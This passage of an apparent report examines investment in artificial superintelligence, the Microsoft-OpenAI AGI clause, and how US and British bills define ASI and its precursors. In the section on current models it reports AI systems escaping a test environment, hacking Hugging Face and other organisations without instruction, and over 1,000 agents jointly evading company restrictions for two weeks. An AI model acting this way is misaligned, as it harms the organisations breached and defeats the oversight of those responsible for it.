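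A year later Meta was still giving both reasons. Zuckerberg said the company had reached milestones towards "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone" and that the core business was strong. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said investment in AI was already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue. She expected the work of Meta Superintelligence Labs to create new sources of revenue and improve the existing business, as ABC Color reports.

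Whether the extra revenue from AI covers the cost of the buildings and equipment depends on how much of Meta's growth AI caused. Meta's quarterly revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier. Spread over an assumed life of five years, $140 billion of buildings and equipment costs $28 billion a year. If AI caused half of the revenue increase, it was adding roughly $27 billion a year, which would almost cover that cost. If it caused a quarter, it would add about $13 billion and fall well short. If it caused three quarters, it would add about $40 billion and easily cover the cost.

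This calculation leaves out electricity, staff and any later growth, so it can't show whether the investment will be profitable. Meta also has not published AI's share of the increase, so an outsider can't tell whether its ordinary business returns 90 or 110 for every 100 it spends.

### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence has no such ordinary business, and had said it would release nothing until it had developed superintelligence. In 2025 investors were putting about $2 billion into it at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its value the previous September, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. It had about 20 employees, so it was valued at roughly $1.5 billion per employee.

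Investors continued to fund Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, took a substantial stake in July 2026, and SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August, SSI had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

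The company has no sales, so almost all of its valuation must depend on what it might do later. A 1% chance of becoming worth $3 trillion would justify a $30 billion valuation, and so would a 10% chance of becoming worth $300 billion. James Cham, a partner at an investment firm that had not invested, called the company "super-high risk" but thought it might change the world, a view an investor could share while expecting to lose the whole investment.

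Even this valuation reflects more than belief in ASI. A larger company might buy Safe Superintelligence for its researchers, or Safe Superintelligence might sell a more modest product first. In August Globes reported that the company might soon unveil a language model. If that model is an ordinary one, the company will have dropped its plan to release nothing before superintelligence, and investors could judge it partly by its sales.

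Nvidia also has a reason to invest that the other backers lack. A laboratory that expands its computing tenfold needs many chips, and if it buys them from Nvidia, some of Nvidia's investment comes back as sales. Nvidia would gain a customer even if Safe Superintelligence never built an ASI.

This company is still the clearest case of investment that depends on the expectation of superintelligence. But the $7 billion it has raised since 2024 is only about 5% of what Meta planned to spend in 2026 alone. Companies with large existing businesses spend far more, and it is harder to tell how much of that spending is motivated by the same expectation.

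### SoftBank and its two explanations

Masayoshi Son has made ASI SoftBank's stated purpose, but much of the company's money has gone to OpenAI, which has paying customers. By December 2025 SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion for a stake of about 11%, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank returns to profit in Q3 as OpenAI bet drives valuation boost*. By 1 October 2026 it had invested $64.6 billion and held about 13%, according to the German market report *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*.

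SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, explained the investment without relying on ASI. He said SoftBank could see OpenAI's technology and business model, talked regularly with its managers, and had "high conviction that the company will lead in developing AI". A company could lead the AI market for decades without building an ASI.

Son and Goto may both be sincere. Son sets SoftBank's direction and wants shareholders to share his ambition, while Goto has to satisfy lenders who will want their money back whether or not ASI arrives. Their explanations don't show how much of the $64.6 billion depends on ASI, even if Son spends 90% of a speech on it. A better test would be how much SoftBank would have invested if Son had expected OpenAI to remain a successful software company, and he may not know the answer.

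### What Microsoft's executives wrote in private

Private documents are better evidence of motives than speeches, because they aren't written to impress the public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft produced many such documents about Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced the investment as support for building AGI. In the same announcement, according to the technology news site GeekWire, Altman said creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history.

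Microsoft's executives had been much less excited. In early 2018 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had visited OpenAI and also seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. In 2017 Microsoft had turned down OpenAI's request for a huge number of computers to use in a project on the video game Dota 2. The executive Jason Zander thought the publicity would help Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but refused to "take a complete bath" for it.

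They changed their minds mainly because of Google. In June 2019 Scott and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the $1 billion. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by using its own systems for training AI, and that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to catch up quickly on its own. He also wanted a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft how Azure needed to improve, according to GeekWire.

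Hood thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure sales than from the investment itself. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to build its own AI instead. None of these arguments depends on achieving AGI or ASI.

As GeekWire points out, Musk's lawyers selected many of the documents as exhibits to support his case, so messages in which executives took AGI more seriously may be missing. But the reasons in the board memo were enough to justify a $1 billion investment by a company of Microsoft's size. The first deal is therefore weak evidence that belief in superhuman AI drives investment, even though OpenAI announced it in those terms.

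#### When the ordinary customer is making the bet

However, the customer Microsoft wanted was buying computers in order to build AGI. That makes "ordinary demand" less ordinary than it looks.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026). OpenAI has contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). It uses some of this computing to answer questions from paying ChatGPT users and some to train models that it hopes will be far more capable.

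In a simplified example, OpenAI pays Microsoft $100, of which $60 is for serving customers and $40 is for training future models. Microsoft can truthfully report $100 of demand. But if OpenAI's investors stopped believing in much more powerful AI, Microsoft would lose part of the $40, whether or not it shared that belief.

Not all of the 40 depends on the belief, because OpenAI would need to train better models to keep up with its rivals even if everyone expected progress to stop well short of ASI. But classifying spending by the reasons companies give will undercount the spending that does depend on it, because a cloud company gives demand as its reason even when the demand comes from a customer betting on ASI.

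### The AGI clause

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also tied money directly to AGI. A provision that became known as the AGI clause limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had built AGI. The clause concerned AGI rather than ASI, but it is an unusually well-documented case of a contract whose terms depended on a vaguely defined future machine.

#### The terms of 2019

OpenAI needed money for computing but didn't want to become a product company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI therefore planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI.

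According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later explained that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI, and that OpenAI's board, then six people, would decide when OpenAI had attained it. The standard was the one in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", which doesn't specify how to count the work or how large a share is "most".

This gave Microsoft an odd stake in OpenAI's progress. Microsoft could sell more as OpenAI's models became more capable, but it would lose the right to sell new ones once they became AGI, so the best model for its licensing business was one just short of AGI. The financial columnist Matt Levine joked in 2023 that OpenAI would pay its investors their capped return and say goodbye, and its benevolent superintelligence would then solve all of humanity's problems.

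#### The profit threshold

A 2023 agreement reportedly added the $100 billion test. The technology publication The Information reported in December 2024 that $100 billion was the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. Willison asks whether AGI had come to mean only that sum.

The Decoder describes the threshold as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have to meet both. On that reading, a machine that did most human work would not be AGI under the contract if it earned little because rivals sold the same thing cheaply. A program that earned $200 billion designing medicines but could do nothing else would not qualify either.

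The threshold made the term easier to apply in one way, because counting money is easier than defining intelligence. But the test was about what a system could earn, so someone still had to forecast its earnings. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. AGI as the contract defined it was therefore probably years away, however capable the models became.

#### The expert panel

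The revised contract of October 2025, which gave an independent panel the job of verifying AGI, also reduced what Microsoft stood to lose. Under the terms that Microsoft published:

- Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers would end at AGI.
- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue would end once the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
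- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, and would now include models built after AGI.

Such a clause can reduce the value of a contract today, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the revenue share is worth $5 billion a year for five years, or $25 billion in total. If there is a 10% chance each year that the panel verifies AGI before that year's payment, the expected total is only about $18.4 billion. Microsoft's rights would be worth about $6.6 billion less, even though nobody had built AGI yet. If Microsoft thought the panel might be wrong or apply a loose definition, it would have to allow for that too.

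#### The end of the clause

The companies kept the definition and the panel in a joint statement of February 2026, then dropped the arrangement two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other companies can now license them too.

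Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirms that the companies scrapped it, and quotes someone familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." AGI would have ended much of that exclusivity anyway, so Microsoft exchanged a right that would have lasted for an unknown time for payments with a fixed end date.

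Nobody ever used the clause to cut Microsoft off, but OpenAI could bargain with the possibility of declaring AGI, and Microsoft was willing to give up something valuable to remove that possibility. Because the agreement attached consequences to AGI, the clause could have this effect without AGI existing or anyone knowing exactly what it was.

Its removal also shows how quickly such an effect can end. In September 2026, Brockman suggested that GPT-6 Astra might qualify as AGI. A year earlier, a formal declaration would have put Microsoft's rights in doubt. By September 2026, it would not have changed the payments, although the question of what counts as AGI was no closer to being settled.

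### The bubble dispute

Critics who call AI investment a bubble argue that companies are paying more for chips, data centres and shares than these will ever earn. The spending was already causing concern in 2025, when Morgan Stanley estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave would spend $400 billion on AI infrastructure that year, according to CNA's *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year*. Meta alone plans capital spending of more than a third of that amount in 2026.

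Revenue has lagged behind spending. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including its investment and the cost of building and running the computers, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. GeekWire reports that he put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025.

The same money can also return to the investor. Microsoft invests in OpenAI, which pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft records those payments as revenue. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months' worth of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI that year. If OpenAI had trouble raising money, Microsoft could lose both a customer and part of the value of its investment.

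Debt makes a failed investment more expensive. Meta arranged $27 billion of private finance for a data centre in Louisiana. Reuters' *Softbank dank OpenAI mit grösstem Gewinn der japanischen Geschichte* reports that SoftBank sold shares in Nvidia and T-Mobile, issued bonds and borrowed to pay for its investments, and that the rating agency S&P considered lowering its credit rating. SoftBank's financing costs reached 462 billion yen, about $2.9 billion, in the third quarter of 2026.

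#### The reply

Defenders of the spending can point out that many people and businesses pay to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, more than twice the $9.5 billion it had earned in total up to March 2025, though the two figures may not count exactly the same things. OpenAI's dependence on investors makes this revenue less secure.

Meta's existing business also remains very profitable. Its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026, before a $9.9 billion legal charge, was $22.9 billion, up 11% on a year earlier. But revenue grew by 26%, so costs rose much faster than sales. Meta can afford to keep investing for some time even if it is wrong about superintelligence, and its profits are not evidence that it is right.

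Stock prices are poor evidence in this dispute. Meta's shares fell by more than 7% after it announced higher spending in October 2025, then rose by almost 50% between the start of 2026 and its results in October 2026. A critic would say that prices also rise in a bubble.

Zuckerberg's fallback is a stronger reply, because a data centre built for superintelligence can be used for other work. But the fallback protects one company better than it would protect all of them. If Meta alone gave up on ASI, it could use the computers for advertising or rent them to others. If every large company did so at the same time, there would be far more computing capacity for sale than customers wanted, and the price would fall. Microsoft and Alphabet could sell spare capacity through their large cloud businesses, but a glut would hurt those businesses most.

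SoftBank's results show how heavily an investor's profits can depend on the valuation of one company. In the financial year to March 2026, it made the largest annual profit of any Japanese company in history, largely because its stake in OpenAI rose in value. From July to September it lost 1.1 trillion yen, about $7 billion, and its shares had fallen by about a third in a year (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*).

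That loss didn't include any fall in the value of OpenAI. At the end of September SoftBank still valued its stake at $99.6 billion, having paid $54.6 billion for it. The $45 billion gain is only on paper, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. SoftBank has since paid another $10 billion, bringing its total to $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company, equivalent to about $500 billion for all of it. OpenAI could therefore lose about 40% of its April 2026 valuation of $852 billion before SoftBank's stake was worth less than it cost.

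The bubble argument is strongest for companies that have borrowed heavily or have nothing to sell, such as SoftBank and Safe Superintelligence. It is much weaker for companies like Microsoft that can pay from profits and use the computers themselves. Meta is in between, because it has an enormous income but now spends slightly more than its operations bring in.

Neither side of this dispute needs to take a view on ASI. S&P was worried that OpenAI might lose ground to Google and Anthropic, which could happen however capable AI becomes. A crash wouldn't show that ASI is impossible. Investors in internet companies lost fortunes after 2000, but the number of internet users kept rising.

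Investors could lose money even if ASI arrives. If five companies built ASI within a few months of each other, competition might pass most of the benefit to their customers. In the illustrative project, ASI added 1,000 to the owner's value, so a 1% chance of ASI was enough to cover the gap of 10. If competition left the owner with 100 of the 1,000, the chance would have to be 10%. If it left the owner with 5, the project would not be worth building even if ASI were certain.

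## How laws and safety proposals define something not yet built

A court can't send anyone to prison for building ASI until a law defines it. Since September 2025, campaigners and legislators in the United States and Britain have written several definitions. Each definition has to describe a machine that nobody has observed, precisely enough for an engineer to know which experiments are legal.

### Five definitions and where they stand

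In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence ban*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This definition is close to Bostrom's 1998 standard.

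A few weeks earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their definition, an ASI must pass three tests at once:

1. It can work effectively on its own for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
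3. It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to pass all three. The bill would require developers to put any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, or pay at least $1 million a day. It wouldn't ban ASI, but the department would advise Congress on whether AI was likely to reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation.

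Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). On 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the planned bill, defined ASI as AI that can "match or exceed" humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

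S. 5493, the bill they introduced on 23 September, defines ASI more narrowly. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes ASI as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that equalled people in 40 out of 100 domains could be an ASI under the summary. It would fail the later definition's performance test, because it doesn't exceed people and 40 domains aren't most of the 100.

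The summary of Sanders's bill came close to banning AGI. Axios notes that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Greg Brockman said might qualify as AGI. If the summary had been law, Brockman would have come close to admitting a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted the British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from no later than May, defines an ASI by what it could do to the state. It must be able to cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft doesn't mention human intelligence, though Sobel's version may differ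 in detail.

| Clause | 2025 statement | S. 2938 | Sanders-Casar summary | S. 5493 | British draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required lead | Significant | None: matching is enough | None: matching is enough | Any lead | Not mentioned |
| Comparison group | All humans | "Human" performance | "Human" performance | "Human" performance | State authorities |
| Range | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Most domains or tasks | A broad range | Most domains | Not mentioned |
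| Danger | Not part of the definition | Required | Enough by itself | Enough by itself | The whole test |
| Consequence | Ban until conditions are met | Advice to Congress | Permanent ban | Permanent ban | Ban, with sentences up to life |

None of these is law. The statement is a petition. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and a broader proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a testing programme with the same name in the same department. S. 5493 was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both US bills will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed them by then. Sobel's is a private member's bill, meaning it doesn't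 come from the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them.

The Trump administration has a different official use for the word. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The new term is supposed to "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the definition of AI in existing law, but the administration had not yet defined it when Business Today published *What is ‘super intelligence’?*

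A president can't amend a statute by changing the terms his departments use, and S. 5493 has its own definition. But the change could confuse debate. Casar attacked Trump for wanting to encourage superintelligence, although Trump was apparently talking about AI in general.

### Human ability or power over the state

Both US bills compare AI with human cognition, but neither specifies which humans or which tasks, questions the research definitions also raise. Hawley and Blumenthal mention decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour as examples, but a court would still have to decide whether "human" performance meant that of an average adult or a specialist.

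The British definition avoids both questions but classifies some systems quite differently. An AI that did every desk job as well as an average employee would pass the cognitive test in S. 2938, but it wouldn't count as an ASI under the British definition unless it could also defeat the police or the army. A computer worm that adapted to each network it entered and shut down military communications might count, even if it couldn't write a sentence and would fail any test of general cognitive ability.

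ControlAI's test is closer to what worries legislators, and applying it doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of a machine's novels. But the result depends on the state's defenses as well as the machine. If the army replaced its vulnerable computers, the same worm could stop counting as an ASI even though its abilities hadn't changed.

The test is also hard to carry out. Nobody can let an AI attack the real armed forces, so experts would have to judge from simulations and from separate tests of hacking, planning and persuasion. The Sanders-Casar bill has the same problem, because its alternative test is whether AI could overthrow the federal government.

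### Why drafters restrict the steps before ASI

A law that lets the police seize a machine is of little use if the machine can defeat them. A successful attack on the people enforcing the ban might be the proof that a machine met the British definition. Drafters therefore restrict precursors, meaning abilities, resources or research aims that they treat as steps towards ASI.

ControlAI's draft has three kinds of precursor and treats each differently:

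- **Resources.** The main one is computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, how much each one uses and, where known, for what purpose.
- **Skills.** These are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can use it with no meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering their training data.
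- **Accelerants.** These are research aims that would make ASI much easier to build. The draft names one, automated AI research, and bans its pursuit outright.

Someone could therefore face a life sentence without building anything close to an ASI, because even a failed attempt to automate AI research would be an offence. The ban applies when an AI would shape the goals or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. A laboratory could still use AI agents in its research if staff approved every such stage, but it could not let the agents choose and run whole projects overnight.

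Deliberately making an AI much better at one of the four skills would also count as helping to develop ASI, even if done with good intentions. A security company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks, to find weak points before criminals did, might therefore be committing a crime. If an AI improved at one of these skills by accident, the court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk, and then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. A convicted company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was more.

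These offences cover only work done in Britain. A Californian company could train a better hacking model at home and still sell it to British customers, as long as the model wasn't an ASI. Partly for this reason, the draft would require the government to seek an international agreement.

S. 5493 restricts systems rather than research. Del Schlangen explains in a November 2026 article in Reason magazine that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company.

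The defining capabilities include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds an AI's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions and give "uplift" (significant help) to people designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The list matters because "could lead to" is so broad on its own. Skill at mathematics or a better memory could lead to superintelligence. But some items on the list are broad too. A poker program that bluffs has some capacity to deceive humans, although nobody would call it a step towards ASI.

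### A current model under each definition

The precursor rules cover today's best AI much more clearly than the definitions of ASI do:

| Test | Would it cover a leading model of late 2026? |
|---|---|
| 2025 statement | No |
| S. 2938, ASI | Arguable, mainly because of the third test |
| Sanders-Casar summary, ASI | Probably |
| S. 5493, ASI | Not if the comparison is with experts; arguable if it is with average people |
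| S. 5493, precursors | Very probably |
| British draft, ASI | Probably not |
| British draft, precursor skills | Yes, at least for hacking |

Current models fall short most clearly under the 2025 statement's definition. They still do worse than competent employees at a good deal of office work, which is too many exceptions to meet a standard of "essentially all."

Hawley and Blumenthal's first two tests are easier to pass. Agents now complete some software tasks that take people more than a day, and GPT-6 Astra arguably matches an average person at most short, well-defined tasks. The third test could be argued either way. It requires only that an AI have the potential to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape control, but this must pose an unprecedented risk to humanity. The result would make little difference to a developer, whose duties under the bill depend on the amount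 of computing it used.

The evidence on hacking is much firmer. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI models also got into four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Nobody told these models to attack those targets, so they meet the British draft's condition of acting independently.

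*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, describes another incident, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

The International AI Safety Report judged that current systems couldn't evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough for people to lose control of them, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. The report came out before these incidents, which weaken the part of its judgement about monitoring. But evading a company's monitoring for two weeks is far short of defeating an army, and it doesn't show that an AI could hold out against a government trying to stop it.

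Even so, the two precursor rules would treat the same hacking model differently. S. 5493 would make possessing it illegal. Under the British draft, a company could keep a model it already had unless ministers issued an emergency order, but it could face prosecution for making the model much better at hacking.

### Would the US bill ban AI already in use?

Schlangen mainly objects that S. 5493 would outlaw today's AI as its sponsors describe it. In their September release, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as precursors.

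A press release isn't a legal finding, and "automate" is ambiguous. No current system automates the whole process of AI research, because people still direct the work, but if automating any part is enough, ordinary software that schedules experiments might qualify. Schlangen accepts that "greatly accelerate" is debatable too. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and many judges would probably call that a great acceleration. But the hacking incidents are enough to support his conclusion, whatever the two terms mean.

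He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Someone who trained a model, found that it could hack and kept it for study would possess a banned system. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so the vague items on the list could put parts of the bill at risk.

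Still, the bill covers existing AI deliberately. Casar said in the same release that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including the ability to develop biological weapons and to build new AI in place of humans. He also told reporters that it wouldn't pause all AI systems. Schlangen's objection is therefore strongest against the bill's title, which suggests a ban on a future machine. Voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise they are also supporting a ban on models companies already use.

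A narrower bill would avoid much of this. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress. That bill would first have to define the term. Schlangen points out that S. 5493 uses it only once and never defines it.

### The case for acting early

The sponsors argue that waiting is more dangerous than acting too soon. Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, and says the driver should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. He and Casar also point out that Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop developing AI that they couldn't make safe, and that Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. On 3 September, Sanders's office said that none of these companies had taken meaningful steps to honour their promises.

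That charge soon needed qualifying, because OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models later that month to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, though it said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both companies chose how long to wait, and Casar objects to voluntary limits on the grounds that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk.

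The speed of AI progress is a better argument for legislating early than broken promises are. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He may be wrong about the date, but laws take a long time to pass and enforce. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would be roughly 100 times longer after two years. If legislators waited for clear evidence of danger and then took two years to pass a law and hire inspectors, they would be regulating very different machines from the ones that had alarmed them.

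Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", the *Los Angeles Times* reports. The Alliance for Secure AI also wants Congress to confront the risk, but it declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

Others object that a ban could also prevent benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also help design a vaccine against it, and that holding back such systems could take away tools people need to survive.

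This is a weak objection to banning ASI alone, because a system can design vaccines without being better than people at nearly everything else. It is a much stronger objection to restricting precursors, because ControlAI's draft would also require developers to manage harmless abilities that might carry over to a dangerous one, such as knowledge of how viruses infect cells, which is useful for both vaccines and weapons.

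The need to act early therefore justifies restricting some of the precursors on these lists, but not all of them. The best candidate for restriction is AI research that proceeds without a person approving each stage, because it could shorten the time available for every other safeguard. The capacity to deceive is one of the worst candidates, since nearly any system that can hold a conversation can also say something false.

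### What earlier laws could name in advance

Legislators have banned things before they existed. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit, although no country was known to have put one there. The negotiators could specify exactly what they were banning because both nuclear weapons and satellites already existed.

Human cloning was harder to define. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Then scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. In November 2001 the High Court decided that the 1990 Act didn't cover human embryos made this way, which left a gap in the law.

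Parliament closed the gap in less than three weeks with the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The higher courts later overturned the High Court's ruling. They held that the 1990 Act had always covered such embryos, because Parliament had meant to regulate embryos however they were made.

The 2001 Act banned something nobody was known to have done, yet any doctor could tell whether they were about to do it. It banned only the last step, so scientists could still clone embryos for research if they had a licence.

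The ASI bills can't ban only the last step, as British cloning law does, because building an ASI may have no recognisable last step. A model's abilities can emerge during training that looks like any other. Unlike a cloned baby, an ASI might also be able to stop the authorities from enforcing the law. The drafters therefore restrict the earlier steps, which the cloning law left open to licensed researchers.

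The closest equivalent to the cloning rule is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in S. 2938, since a developer can count operations before training begins. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years and fall outside the testing programme. The energy secretary could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

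### OpenAI's movable limit

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest two principles for the whole industry: there should be evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor what their models are doing.

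Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI they couldn't understand, even if it fully shared human intentions. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Unlike the Sanders-Casar ban, their proposal would eventually allow ASI. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

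The limits could also rise as people become more capable. This creates a loophole if "people" includes AI users, because each new model would make its users more capable and so help to justify a better model. Genewein and colleagues avoided the same problem by comparing ASI with experts limited to 2010 technology.

#### How perplexity works

A movable limit needs a scale, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other tests. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the idea builds on a 22 November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

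Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next piece. The score uses the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

In this formula, n is the number of pieces, and p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities. If a passage has two pieces and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. This matches the average uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every piece a probability of 1 would score 1.

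Prediction can require understanding. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a new detective story, a model has to follow the clues. A fall in prediction error can therefore be a sign of growing general ability.

But scores are hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose two models both give a 500-character passage a total probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. If the first divides it into 100 pieces and the second into 200, their perplexities are 2⁴ = 16 and 2² = 4. The second looks far better, even though both predicted the passage equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character would fix this, since both would score 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 bits per character.

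The companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of the training data, because a model that has memorised a passage can predict it very well. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Perplexity also can't show how much smarter a model is than people. Language models have predicted the next piece of text better than humans for years, including when they were much worse at most kinds of work. Someone would have to use other tests to decide which perplexity score means "slightly smarter than people" and which means "far too smart". Those tests would raise the same questions about which people and which tasks to use for the comparison.

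#### What perplexity misses

A limit on perplexity might change how laboratories train their models without slowing the laboratories down. It could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well.

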